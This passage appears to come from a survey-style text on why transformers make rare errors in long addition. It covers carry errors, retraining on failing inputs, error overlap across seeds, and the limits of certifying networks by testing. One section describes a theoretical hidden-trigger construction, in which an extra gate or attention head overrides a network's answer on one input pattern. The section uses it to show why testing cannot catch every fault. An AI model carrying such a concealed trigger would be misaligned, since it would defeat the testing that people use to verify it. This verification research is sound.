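Errors in long addition can look just as sporadic. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 25 million parameters on 30 million random additions of up to 40 digits. The networks wrote the units digit first, and a marker beside each digit showed which column it belonged to. The best of ten networks got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums entirely right, which means fewer than about one wrong digit in 5,000.

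Zhou and colleagues looked for a pattern in the errors and found none. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90 per cent of the errors were single wrong digits. Overall, these were spread evenly along the number and were about as common with a carry as without one. The researchers conclude that carrying was not the main obstacle and suggest attention glitches as a possible cause.

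The evidence against carrying as the cause is weaker than it looks. A single missed carry usually makes only one digit wrong, because the mistake spreads only if the digits in the column that should have received the carry sum to nine, which happens one time in ten. Occasional carry errors would therefore also affect a single digit about 90 per cent of the time. The even split between columns with and without a carry doesn't rule out carry errors either, because a network that drops and invents carries equally often would produce the same split. The size of the errors would be a better test, since carry errors would make the wrong digits too high or too low by exactly one.

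The errors were spread evenly along the number, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the network fails only in columns beyond the fortieth. But they all occurred on numbers longer than any in training, where the networks' accuracy also varied greatly with the seed. The same networks made no errors at lengths they had trained on, so these results don't show that a network fails on familiar problems.

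### Long addition in commercial language models

Much larger models also make errors in long addition. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues reported giving commercial models 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asking for just the answer. They sorted most of the errors into two groups.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. An answer counted as misaligned if its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, with shifts of up to ten places. A random answer would match less than once in 10,000 times.

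In a borderline carry error, the first wrong digit is one too high next to a column that totals nine, or one too low next to a column that totals ten, counting any incoming carry. Digits that were off by one for unrelated reasons would rarely appear next to a column with the matching total, so the large number of matches suggests that the errors come from carrying.

The two groups accounted for 87.9 per cent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's errors were borderline carries, while misalignment was the most common error for GPT-5 and Gemini. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither group.

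Newer models have replaced all three, so these error rates don't describe current systems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, published in November 2026, tested one language model at three stages of training rather than the successors of these systems. The model's accuracy was 96.8 to 100 per cent on long carry chains, but only 65.6 to 73.8 per cent on a set labelled "carry distractors". This is surprising if each borderline column adds a separate risk of error, since long chains contain more of these columns. However, the results combine prompts that asked only for an answer with prompts that let the model write out its working, and writing it out could make long chains much easier.

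### Were the carry errors independent?

Bie and colleagues tested their idea of independent slips, in which every borderline column carries the same small chance *p* of an error, on problems with exactly 15 such columns, which typically had about 75 digits. They kept only the problems that a model answered correctly or got wrong through a borderline carry, and chose *p* to match the model's error rate on them. They then counted how many borderline columns the model got right before its first mistake. If the slips are independent, the chance of exactly *i* correct columns before a mistake is

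*p*(1 − *p*)^*i*.

The fit was often close, particularly for Gemma 3 27B. The models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline column, which is consistent with their generally better accuracy on the final digits.

This is a weak test for accurate models. If *p* is 1 per cent, the curve is almost flat, with the first mistake only 13 per cent less likely to fall on the last borderline column than on the first. Many other processes would produce a similar curve. GPT-5 also made too few carry errors at each position to establish the shape of the curve.

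A completely regular flaw could also pass the test. If a model always failed at borderline columns with a 7 above a 2 and never failed anywhere else, its first mistake would still follow the curve, because random numbers scatter those columns independently. The test shows that a mistake in one column does little to predict a mistake in the next, but it can't show that the model would sometimes get the same column right. Researchers could check this by giving the model the same problem several times and by placing the same pair of digits in different problems.

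Independent slips are therefore compatible with the one-column lookahead proposed by Baeumel and colleagues, which predicts which columns are at risk but not which of those will fail. The two studies are also hard to compare. Baeumel and colleagues tested small open models on sums of three-digit numbers, often more than two per sum, and examined the first digit of the answer. Bie and colleagues tested mainly large commercial models on pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long, and some of these models can work through intermediate steps before answering. The most similar models in the two studies are Gemma-2-9B in the lookahead study and Gemma 3 27B in the later one.

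### Small errors that add up

Measuring accuracy at different lengths is another way to test whether errors are independent. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) studied repetitive tasks such as reversing a list, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It reports that a formula that assumes an independent chance of error at each output token fits the results poorly.

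They propose instead that attention is slightly inaccurate at every token and that these inaccuracies add up. The model outputs a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Because the tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits, the inaccuracies tend to push in the same direction, and their typical total grows in proportion to the length of the task. The formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, accuracy at length *c* is

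1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

The next table compares this with independent slips when both give 99 per cent accuracy at length 20.

| Length | Independent slips (%) | Accumulating errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99 | 99 |
| 40 | 98 | 68 |
| 60 | 97 | 40 |
| 80 | 96 | 25 |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for a long stretch and then falls steeply. A network that lacks a step needed for long inputs could produce much the same curve, so a sudden drop in accuracy is not enough to show that a step is missing.

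Raju and Netrapalli tested eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. The formula fit several tasks well but failed completely in one example. A close fit does not confirm the mechanism, because they inferred the inaccuracies from the final answers rather than measuring them inside the models. Their result also need not conflict with the independent carry slips, because Bie and colleagues kept the number of borderline columns fixed and left out other kinds of error. Misalignment, the most common error for Gemini 2.5 Pro, spoils many digits at once, so a count of fully correct answers would not behave as if each digit failed independently.

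### Patterns behind random-looking errors

An error may look random simply because nobody has found its pattern. For example, the wrong answer 5679006 to 555555 + 123456 is what results from misaligning the numbers by shifting 555555 one place to the left before adding. The size of the shift also appears to be related to how a model groups digits. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, and Bie and colleagues found evidence that both group digits in threes. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read digits one at a time, usually shifted by one.

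*The Shape of Addition* studied the language model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers and argues that the model's carry errors are not random noise. It proposes that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. A column's carry potential is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. A small error in the estimate changes the carry only when the potential is close to a whole number, and the observed errors did cluster there.

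For the hundreds column of 147 + 293, the potential is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, well above 1. For 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. If the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the model almost never misses the carry in 147 + 293 but misses it in 147 + 255 about 34 per cent of the time.

For the leading digit of 5555555555 + 4444444448, the potential is 1.0000000003, and changing the final 8 to a 4 makes it 0.9999999999. With any realistic amount of noise, this carry would be no better than a guess. A network with a noisy estimate would therefore add most numbers correctly but fail on long carry chains, as if it could look only a few digits ahead.

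This account also fits the borderline carries in long addition. In a sum of two numbers, a column total of nine or ten, including the incoming carry, corresponds exactly to a potential between 0.9 and 1.1 for the column to its left. If the account is right, errors should be most common at the middle of that range. Bie and colleagues' test gives every borderline column the same chance of failure, so it doesn't check this prediction.

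The noise still needs an explanation. A small network that always outputs its most probable digit gives the same answer to the same problem, so its errors must depend on details of the input that the carry potential leaves out. For example, 5274638195 + 4725361808 has the same column sums as 5555555555 + 4444444448, and so the same potential everywhere. If a network solved one and failed on the other, closeness to the threshold might explain why both were difficult, but the different results would have to come from the digits themselves.

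## Does training on the failing inputs cure them, and how far does the cure reach?

The most common way to investigate a failure is to add failing inputs to the training data and retrain the network. The score on similar inputs usually rises, but this could happen for several reasons. Knowing which other inputs improve and which get worse is more useful.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this into a general test for language models. It starts with a network that does well on an ordinary test but badly on a "challenge" set. The network trains briefly on a small sample of the challenge set, and the researcher then scores it on both tests. The paper distinguishes three outcomes:

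- The network does well on both tests. Its original training data probably lacked variety.
- Neither score changes. The network has a weakness that a few examples can't fix.
- The ordinary score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two sets conflict in some way, for instance because certain answers are more common in one than in the other.

Most of the experiments used the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One challenge set added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence. Training on a hundred of these examples closed more than 90 per cent of the gap between one network's ordinary and challenge scores. Misspelled words remained a problem after training on as many as 1,000 examples, even for a version of the network that read words letter by letter.

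Another challenge set seemed to require arithmetic. Training on a hundred of its examples closed the whole gap for one network, although the network's ordinary score fell substantially. The network probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules, based on where "more than" and "less than" appeared, gave the right answer 82 per cent of the time.

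*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem with a network learning inferences such as "3 apples" implies "more than 2 apples". The network seemed to succeed after about 10,000 examples, which by the logic of inoculation means that the original data had lacked such cases. But when trained only on numbers from 30 to 49, it stayed below 70 per cent accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. The training range contains only 400 ordered pairs of numbers, so the network could have seen each pair about 50 times and memorised which number was larger.

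Training on failing inputs sometimes fixes other kinds of failure too. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), Min, McCoy and colleagues studied a network that largely ignored word order and treated "The lawyer saw the actor" as implying "The actor saw the lawyer". They supplemented its training set of 297,000 sentence pairs with up to 1,215 pairs in which the subject and object were swapped. Accuracy on problems where word order mattered rose from 28 to 73 per cent. Accuracy also rose from 41 to 89 per cent on a type of sentence with prepositional phrases, which the added examples did not target, but reached only 13 per cent on passive sentences.

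Min and colleagues conclude that the network already represented much of the relevant grammar and needed only a few examples to start using it. They suggest that the network may have lacked the necessary representation in cases where the improvement did not generalize.

### Applying the test to carries

Suppose that a ten-digit adder fails when a carry crosses more than three columns, and a researcher adds problems with carries that cross four to six. The results could point to several explanations:

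| Result after retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the added problems improve | The network memorised them |
| New problems with carries of four to six columns improve, but longer carries still fail | The network learned a carrying step with a limited range |
| Carries of seven to nine columns also improve | The network learned a more general carrying step |
| Nothing improves | The network can't learn the step in this format, or it needs more examples |
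| Long carries improve but ordinary additions get worse | The new training displaced something the network had learned |

If the original errors were scattered, training on the failing problems should improve accuracy on them but leave the overall error rate about the same. The network could already solve nearly identical problems, so it had little general skill to gain from the added ones.

A network can plausibly memorise individual problems only when there are few of them. A carry runs from the units through both other columns in 4,500 three-digit additions, so a training set could include nearly all of them. The equivalent number for ten digits is 45 billion. A network that trains on a few thousand of those and solves new ones must have learned something more general. Testing on new problems is less informative for the cured counting program, because it had probably trained on every possible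 row with a count of seven.

Wang and colleagues' retrained Gemma2-2B and the Neural GPUs trained on 20-digit carries both learned to carry, but only over a limited range.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a cure that reached further. The networks first learned to add numbers of up to ten digits, then trained for ten rounds on data they had generated themselves, with numbers of up to 19 digits. The researchers tested them on at least 500 problems for each length of cascading carry. Networks that wrote the units digit first stayed nearly perfect up to 20 carries, although they had never trained on cascades that long. Networks that wrote the leading digit first, which is harder when cascades are long, got 80 per cent of the 20-carry problems right.

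### A network that had seen every column rule

Shintani repeatedly retrained a small one-layer network, fixing one kind of error at a time. Its training data contained all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These problems include all 200 column rules of decimal addition, since each of the 100 pairs of digits occurs both with and without an incoming carry. The network still failed on three-digit numbers.

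Averaged over five seeds, the network's exact match fell from 92.0 per cent in the familiar format to 0.08 per cent when the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. The network had learned a separate code for each position in the text, and the extra zeros moved the plus sign and most of the digits to positions where it had not seen them.

Changing how the network handled position helped little. Two designs that encode the structure of addition raised the share of correct characters from 20 per cent to 33 and 36 per cent, but almost no answer was entirely right. Training on both formats raised exact match on the longer format to 44 per cent but lowered it on the original format from 92 to 59 per cent. These scores are low, especially since the tests used the same sums as the training data. The network still failed every three-digit problem in which nothing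 carried into the hundreds.

Shintani then investigated how the network chose the hundreds digit. All the training numbers were below 100, so the hundreds digit of the answer was 1 if the tens produced a carry and 0 otherwise. A network that just copies the carry into this position makes no mistakes in training, but for 241 + 320 it would write 0 in the hundreds place instead of 5. The training data covered every rule for adding a column of digits, but hardly any of them in the hundreds column.

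To test this explanation, he compared networks trained with targeted examples, an equal number of repeated familiar sums, or no extra data. The table shows their exact-match accuracy on three-digit additions, in per cent.

| Extra training data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Repeated familiar sums | 0 | 0.02 | 1.16 |
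| Targeted examples | 3.32 | 4.50 | 2.50 |

The targeted examples changed the network's scores much more than its exact match. The network scores each possible output before choosing one. With no extra data, it scored the carry flag between 99 and 288 points above the correct digit in three sets of test cases. Repeating familiar sums widened the gap slightly, to between 102 and 336 points. With the targeted examples, the correct digit scored 30 to 110 points above the carry flag.

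The exact-match scores stayed low because the network now made a different mistake. On problems with no carry into the hundreds, it got the first two digits of the answer right 69 per cent of the time, up from 0.02 per cent. But in those cases it got both remaining digits right only 4.8 per cent of the time, which gives the 3.3 per cent exact match in the table. Someone who looked only at exact match would have concluded that the targeted data barely worked.

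The control makes it unlikely that extra training alone caused the reversal. It does not show which feature of the targeted examples mattered, because the repeated sums used only numbers below 100. A control with ordinary three-digit sums could test whether the network needed examples aimed at the carry flag or just larger numbers.

### The later repairs

The next experiment started from a network whose carry problem was largely repaired and compared four equal-sized sets of extra data. The figures are again exact match in per cent.

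| Extra training data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| Examples that teach the upper digits | 32.6 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Examples that teach the lower digits | 39.6 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| Examples that teach the lower digits together with the correct upper ones | 54.1 | 70.0 | 58.5 |

The network already got many upper digits right and mainly failed to produce the lower digits that belonged with them, so more training on upper digits barely helped. The most effective examples also worked best in a larger two-layer network, where they raised exact match to 72–75 per cent and beat the lower-digit examples in all five seeds. But even the control in the table scored at least nine times as high as the best group in the carry experiment, so much of the overall improvement must have come before this comparison.

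When the two-layer network still got an answer wrong but had the first two digits right, the tens digit was the only mistake 95 to 97 per cent of the time. That digit tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Mishandling the carry from the units could cause this pattern, because wrongly adding a carry turns a 9 into a 0, and missing one turns a 0 into a 9.

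A final set of examples aimed at the direction of these errors raised exact match on problems with a carry into the thousands from 66.4 to 82.2 per cent, averaged over ten seeds. Less specific examples aimed at the tens digit reached 76.7 per cent.

These experiments don't help much in explaining why a near-perfect network fails on a rare input, because the networks tested were much less accurate. The original network got 8 per cent of its own training problems wrong, and the best repaired group still failed on 18 per cent of the problems with a carry into the thousands. A network that adds almost all random numbers correctly must already handle the format, treat the hundreds as a digit and combine the upper and lower digits properly, so its remaining failures probably have other causes.

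### Longer numbers from a few examples

Older experiments show that a network sometimes needs very few examples to handle longer numbers. Kruthoff trained a two-layer network on three-digit sums, with room in its input for six digits. Halfway through training, it got about 20 per cent of six-digit sums right, but by the end this had fallen to 2 per cent. After further training on 500 six-digit sums, the halfway version scored 94 per cent on six-digit sums and 97 per cent on three-digit sums.

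The network's weights seem to have changed little. Their norm, a measure of overall size, rose by only 0.2 per cent, from about 481 to 482. This is weak evidence by itself, because weights can change a great deal without changing their norm. The better evidence is that the extra training made only 50 small updates. The halfway version already had attention patterns that matched up the digits of six-digit numbers, and the extra training made them clearer. Like the language network of Min and colleagues, this network seems to have had most of what it needed before it saw the new examples.

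Kruthoff also tried including the long examples in training from the start. Adding 100 six-digit sums to about 150,000 shorter ones gave 93 per cent accuracy on six-digit sums. These networks produced all the digits of the answer at once. In networks that write one digit at a time, as most language models do, 500 long examples raised accuracy to only 59 per cent and made three-digit addition less accurate.

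These scores don't show whether the training fixed errors on long carries. Fewer than 2 per cent of random six-digit sums contain a carry that crosses two or more columns, so a network could get all of those sums wrong and still score 94 per cent.

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced priming, which means adding a few long examples to the training set. Its networks learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three, but got nothing right when the first factor had six or more digits. When 50 of the 5,000 first factors in the training set had 35 digits, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent for both 5-digit and 35-digit first factors. Priming failed with fewer than 25 of these long examples.

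The training program paired each of the 50 first numbers with a new random multiplier every time that number came up, so the training data could include tens of thousands of different problems. Even so, the networks succeeded on new 35-digit numbers, which they could not have memorised.

Priming did not help with lengths missing from the added examples. Networks primed with 35-digit numbers handled only that additional length, and networks primed with even lengths failed on odd ones. Covering every length from 6 to 35 took 500 examples spread across all of them. A network that had learned a general procedure for multiplication should not fail at 33 digits and succeed at 34. The examples may have taught it where to find the digits in each format. Finding the digits was also the first obstacle for Shintani's network.

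Networks did better on addition. With position codes based on the distance between tokens, some networks trained only on numbers of up to five digits got more than 97 per cent of 15-digit sums right. Jelassi and colleagues examined the errors of a network that got 57 per cent of 20-digit sums right and found that almost all involved at least three carries, including at least two in a row.

These addition errors don't seem to come from a difficulty with long carries. About 98.5 per cent of random 20-digit sums have two carries in a row, and once a sum had that many, more carries and longer runs did not lower accuracy further. A network that could carry only a short distance should do worse on longer runs, although the columns in a run can also each create their own carry instead of passing one along. The researchers applied priming, which adds a few long examples to the training set, to multiplication,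 so their results don't show whether it would fix these addition errors.

### Controls for a retraining test

A fair comparison needs equal amounts of extra data, because adding data can change a network's accuracy whatever the new examples contain. In Lee and colleagues' frequency-ranking task, requesting 50,000 ordinary examples instead of 20,000 lowered the average share of correct tokens from 81.8 to 69.2 per cent, and every network trained on the larger set did worse than all of those trained on the smaller one.

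More data can also make no difference. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), networks learned patterns in strings of up to 50 symbols and were then tested on strings of up to 500. Ten times as many training examples did not change which kinds of pattern they could handle at the longer lengths.

One way to hold the amount of training data constant is to replace examples instead of adding them. *The Imitation Game* (2025) keeps the total number of training problems fixed while changing the proportions of short, medium and long ones. Its networks write out their working. A small share of longer problems was enough to bring them close to their best performance.

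A test of carrying also needs a control for unusual digits. A researcher who adds long carries to the training data could train a comparison network on the same runs of columns that sum to nine, but with no carry entering them. If both networks improve equally on long carries, practice at carrying did not cause the improvement.

The researcher should then test the retrained network on carries longer than any in its training data, in numbers of a length it has already seen. For a ten-digit adder, the training data could include carries of up to six columns and the test carries of seven to nine. If the numbers were longer too, a failure could have two causes. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that a small Llama model trained on arithmetic collapsed on longer sums, and points out that such a test depends both on representing longer numbers and on applying the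 addition procedure to them.

The researcher must also keep the test cases out of the retraining data, which is easy to get wrong when the data change from round to round. Vejendla, for example, counted every length above three digits as unseen in the test, but retrained on numbers of up to 11 digits in later rounds.

Results from a single seed can mislead, so each dataset should be tested with several. Shintani trained networks on the targeted and control data with matching seeds, and the final repair did better than the control in nine of the ten pairs. If the two datasets were equally good, the repair would do better in at least nine pairs only about 1 per cent of the time.

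Liu, Schwartz and Smith tried several learning rates and reported the result from the one that scored best on the challenge set, which probably makes training on the failing inputs look somewhat more effective than it was.

Finally, the researcher has to check that the network hasn't become worse at something else. When Jelassi and colleagues trained an already trained network only on 35-digit multiplication, it learned the new length from 1,000 examples but could no longer multiply five-digit numbers. Mixing the new examples with the old ones avoided this, but mixing doesn't always prevent the problem. Lee and colleagues also trained their sorting networks on a mixture, and the targeted errors disappeared but the networks made more errors overall.

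A random test can easily miss such damage in a near-perfect network. If a network that fails on one problem in a million starts to fail 100 times as often, it still has a 37 per cent chance of solving 10,000 random problems without an error. The researcher therefore has to search the retrained network for new failing inputs as thoroughly as the original, including among the kinds of problem that the original always got right.

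## Do separately trained models fail on the same inputs?

A researcher can train many networks that differ only in their random seed and compare the inputs on which they fail. If all the networks fail on the same inputs, the cause is something the runs have in common. If they fail on different inputs, chance during training probably determined which ones. Price and colleagues found both patterns in Neural GPUs trained to multiply. Networks trained from different seeds failed on different zero-padded numbers, but all of them failed on long carries.

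### Allowing for chance

Two accurate networks agree on most problems whatever methods they use, so the overlap between their errors means little until it is compared with chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure called error consistency. If two networks have accuracies *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, the share of problems that both get right or both get wrong should be

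*c* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If the observed share is *o*, the error consistency is

κ = (*o* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

which is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce and 1 when the two networks fail on exactly the same problems.

Suppose that two adders each get 100 of 10,000 problems wrong. By chance they would share one error and agree on 98.02 per cent of the problems. If they share 50 errors instead, they agree on 99 per cent, and κ is about 0.5.

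A high κ does not show that two networks use the same method. One adder might fail on a nine-column carry because it looks only six columns ahead, while another might fail because its estimate of the carry is too noisy. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared method.

A low κ can also mislead, because an input can be hard for every network even if some of them get it right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. Some images had higher failure rates than others, but knowing that a network failed on one image was almost no help in predicting whether it would fail on another. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks got one image right and 60.7 per cent got a second one right. If the two results were independent, we would expect 21.97 per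 cent to get both right, and 21.83 per cent did.

Two networks can have the same weakness and still fail on different inputs. If each of 10,000 hard inputs causes an error in one network in 1,000, a typical network makes about ten errors, but only about one pair of networks in 100 will fail on the same input.

### Causes that all the runs share

When separately trained models fail on the same inputs, the cause could be a missing step or undersampling, since either can affect every run. Two counting networks that Lee and colleagues trained from different seeds failed on a row of seven 4s. All five networks with the same design got that row right after training on richer data, so the architecture did not cause the failures. Undersampling or a missing step could also explain why most of the 1,121 Neural GPU adders failed at nearly the same carry length.

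Wrong labels may also cause separately trained models to fail on the same inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 got the same 526 of 9,815 test examples wrong, and some of those examples arguably had the wrong answer in the dataset. Arithmetic avoids this problem because ordinary code computes the answers. The copies also started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final classifier and the order of the data, so they had more in common than networks trained from scratch.

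The BERT experiment also shows why the comparison needs structured tests, since an ordinary test can miss the effect of the seed. The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test, but between 0 and 66 per cent on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

To find out which shared factor matters, a researcher has to vary the factors separately. Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data, and attribute the large differences on 100-digit addition to both. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that even with the same dataset, five seeds differed widely on additions longer than those in the main training task. Accuracy at those lengths also fluctuated within a single run, so a comparison of seeds needs a baseline, such as the overlap in failures between two checkpoints of the same network.

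It would also be useful to train each seed on a freshly drawn training set. If a shared failure then disappeared, an accidental gap in the original dataset probably caused it. If the failure persisted, the cause could be the architecture or a kind of problem that is rare in every random draw.

A seed that gives a good model may give a worse one after a small change to the training setup. When Lee and colleagues raised the share of hard examples in their sorting data from 30 to 50 per cent, the seed whose model had sorted everything correctly produced 14 failures, while the worst seed went from 68 failures to one. By contrast, Quirke and colleagues, whose training data included many long carries, report that their addition networks were not sensitive to the seed.

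### Scattered in one model, shared across many

Errors that look scattered in a single model can be shared by many models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 language models on families of four similar, simple prompts, running each prompt six times. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one prompt and solved the other three every time. These errors would count as scattered under the definition used for arithmetic.

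Different models tended to fail on the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for 61 per cent of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43 per cent that would be expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. Something about particular prompts evidently makes them harder, but the comparison can't identify what, especially since language models often share much of their training text.

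*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that three Llama models shared only 0.7 per cent of their errors on five-digit multiplication, compared with 35.7 per cent on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Each figure is the number of errors common to all three models divided by the number of problems that at least one of them got wrong. A single model with few errors would keep this ratio low even if the other two got all the same problems wrong, so the figures are weaker evidence than a comparison with the overlap expected by chance would be.

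### 150 networks that check additions

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis made the most detailed comparison of this kind for small transformers, using their networks that check proposed answers to binary additions. Each network had four layers and about 205,000 parameters. It computed the sum without access to the proposed answer, then compared the two. During training, it also learned to predict the sum and carry in each column.

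The researchers tested the networks every 500 training steps and accepted only those with no errors on two fixed sets of problems. They then tested 150 accepted networks at each length on the quarter of number pairs held out of training. For each pair, the test contained the correct sum and every version of it with one bit wrong.

| | 8 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
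| Networks with errors, out of 150 | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Median errors in a faulty network | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Most errors in any network | 2 | 29 | 292 |
| Distinct test examples that any network got wrong | 2 | 72 | 2,515 |
| Fewest test examples that would expose every faulty network | 1 | 10 | 40 |

No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks failed on the same test example. Of the 44 faulty 12-bit networks, 40 had no errors in common with one another. Exposing all the faulty networks therefore takes almost as many examples as there are faulty networks.

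Finding those examples is much harder. A random sample needs about 3 million of the 3.1 million examples to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error from each of the ten networks, mainly because one of the 10-bit networks made only one error in the whole test.

The narrower test covered only likely trouble spots, namely correct sums and sums with an error in one of the three highest bits. It found none of one 12-bit network's mistakes. That network accepted every correct sum in the test, so its only mistakes were accepting some wrong sums. In those cases, it probably had a borderline score for one of the lower bits rather than having computed the wrong sum.

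The jump from one faulty network at 8 bits to 44 at 12 bits exaggerates the rise in the error rate, because the 12-bit test had 358 times as many examples. Averaged over all 150 networks, the rate rose from about 0.08 errors per million test examples at 8 bits to 0.15 at 10 bits and 0.29 at 12 bits.

Sparser training data could explain that rise. The networks trained for up to 80,000 updates, enough to draw each 8-bit training pair about 90 times and each 10-bit pair about five times. At 12 bits, 80,000 updates could cover at most a quarter of the pairs. Longer numbers also allow longer carries, so these results don't isolate the effect of the data.

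### Different inputs, possibly one weakness

The lack of overlap at 10 bits is weak evidence that each network had its own fault, because chance alone would produce it. If the 72 errors were scattered at random over 3.1 million examples, the expected number of shared errors would be about 0.0006. Even if all ten networks' errors came from a common pool of 20,000 hard examples, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no overlap. The result only makes a common pool of fewer than about 700 examples unlikely.

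At 12 bits, 40 examples are enough to expose errors in 44 networks, so at least four pairs of networks must have failed on the same example. If the errors had fallen on random additions, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Some additions were therefore harder than others for networks trained this way, even though most of the errors fell on different inputs.

The kinds of error also suggest a shared weakness. At 10 bits, 65 of the 72 errors were in the likely trouble spots, which make up a third of the test. If all test examples were equally likely to fail, we would expect 24 errors there.

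That comparison is too generous, however, because a network that gets one bit of a sum wrong should make two errors, rejecting the correct sum and accepting the version with that bit wrong. The trouble spots include every correct sum, so they would contain at least half of these errors whichever bit was wrong. If all 11 bits were equally likely to be wrong, about 46 of the 72 errors would be in them.

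The actual figure of 65 is still much higher. The highest bits depend on carries from all the lower columns, so trouble with long carries is a natural explanation. But errors in several bits at once would also raise the figure, because the network would then reject both the correct sum and all the one-bit alternatives.

Comparing carry patterns would be a better test than comparing individual inputs. If one network fails on an addition with a carry across eight columns, the researcher can give every other network several hundred additions with the same pattern. If the other networks all fail on a few per cent of these additions, they have the same weakness, and the seed only determines which digits trigger it. If they solve every addition, the first network's failure was probably due to chance in its own training.

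### Why no short list of tests catches every fault

Ten examples were enough to identify the faulty 10-bit networks only because the researchers already knew where each one failed. To certify a new network from examples, a tester needs a set of problems on which any faulty network would make at least one mistake.

Finding a failing input is easy when there is only one possible fault. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules "the first number is greater" and "the first number is at least as large" on pairs of binary numbers. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion random pairs of 32-bit numbers. Random testing would almost never distinguish them, but a tester who knows both rules can do so with one pair of equal numbers.

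The theorem of Back de Luca and Fountoulakis concerns a much larger set of possible faults. They illustrate it with circuits built from threshold gates, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. Two gates can check whether *a* + *b* = *z*. A third gate that switches on only when *a* is 5 can be given enough weight to force the circuit to accept. The circuit then accepts any sum when *a* is 5, including 5 + 2 = 0, but is still right for every other value of *a*.

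With three-bit numbers, *a* has eight possible values, so there are eight faulty circuits of this kind. Each test problem contains only one value of *a* and can expose only one of these circuits, so ruling them all out takes at least eight problems. With 64-bit numbers, it takes at least 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

The extra gate can respond to any pattern of *t* input bits, not just to the value of *a*. Each pattern defines one of the theorem's 2^*t* blocks of inputs, and each block needs its own test. If the pattern covers all the input bits, each block is a single input, and the tester has to try every input.

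Certifying what a circuit computes can take far more examples if the alternatives may have one extra gate. One ten-input circuit switches on when exactly one input is on or when all ten are. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that 67 well-chosen examples distinguish it from every other function that two threshold gates can compute. If the alternatives may have a third gate, certification requires all 1,024 possible input combinations.

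In a transformer, one extra attention head in the last layer can do the same job as the extra gate. The head gives each position a score of 2 if its bit contradicts the chosen pattern, 1 if it matches, and 0 if the pattern doesn't include that position. The theorem assumes that a head attends only to the positions with the highest score. If any bit contradicts the pattern, the head therefore attends only to contradicting positions and outputs 0. If every bit in the pattern matches, the head outputs 1, and a large weight lets that 1 override the network's answer.

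The theorem still holds when each test is chosen using earlier answers, because a faulty network gives the same answers as a correct one until a test falls in the block of inputs where it fails. The theorem no longer applies if a small error rate is acceptable, but for ten-digit addition even a rate of one in 10,000 allows 10^16 failing problems.

### Faults that training produces

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis do not settle whether the biases of training make certification easier than it is in the theorem's worst case. Nobody inserted a trigger into their addition checkers, and 106 of the 150 networks at 12 bits made no errors on the held-out problems.

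Training networks from many seeds can show which faults are likely, but the inputs that broke those networks are a poor test for a new one. The ten faulty 10-bit networks had no errors in common, so the failing inputs from any nine of them would not have revealed the tenth's faults. New problems with the same carry patterns would be more likely to reveal them, if the networks share a weakness.

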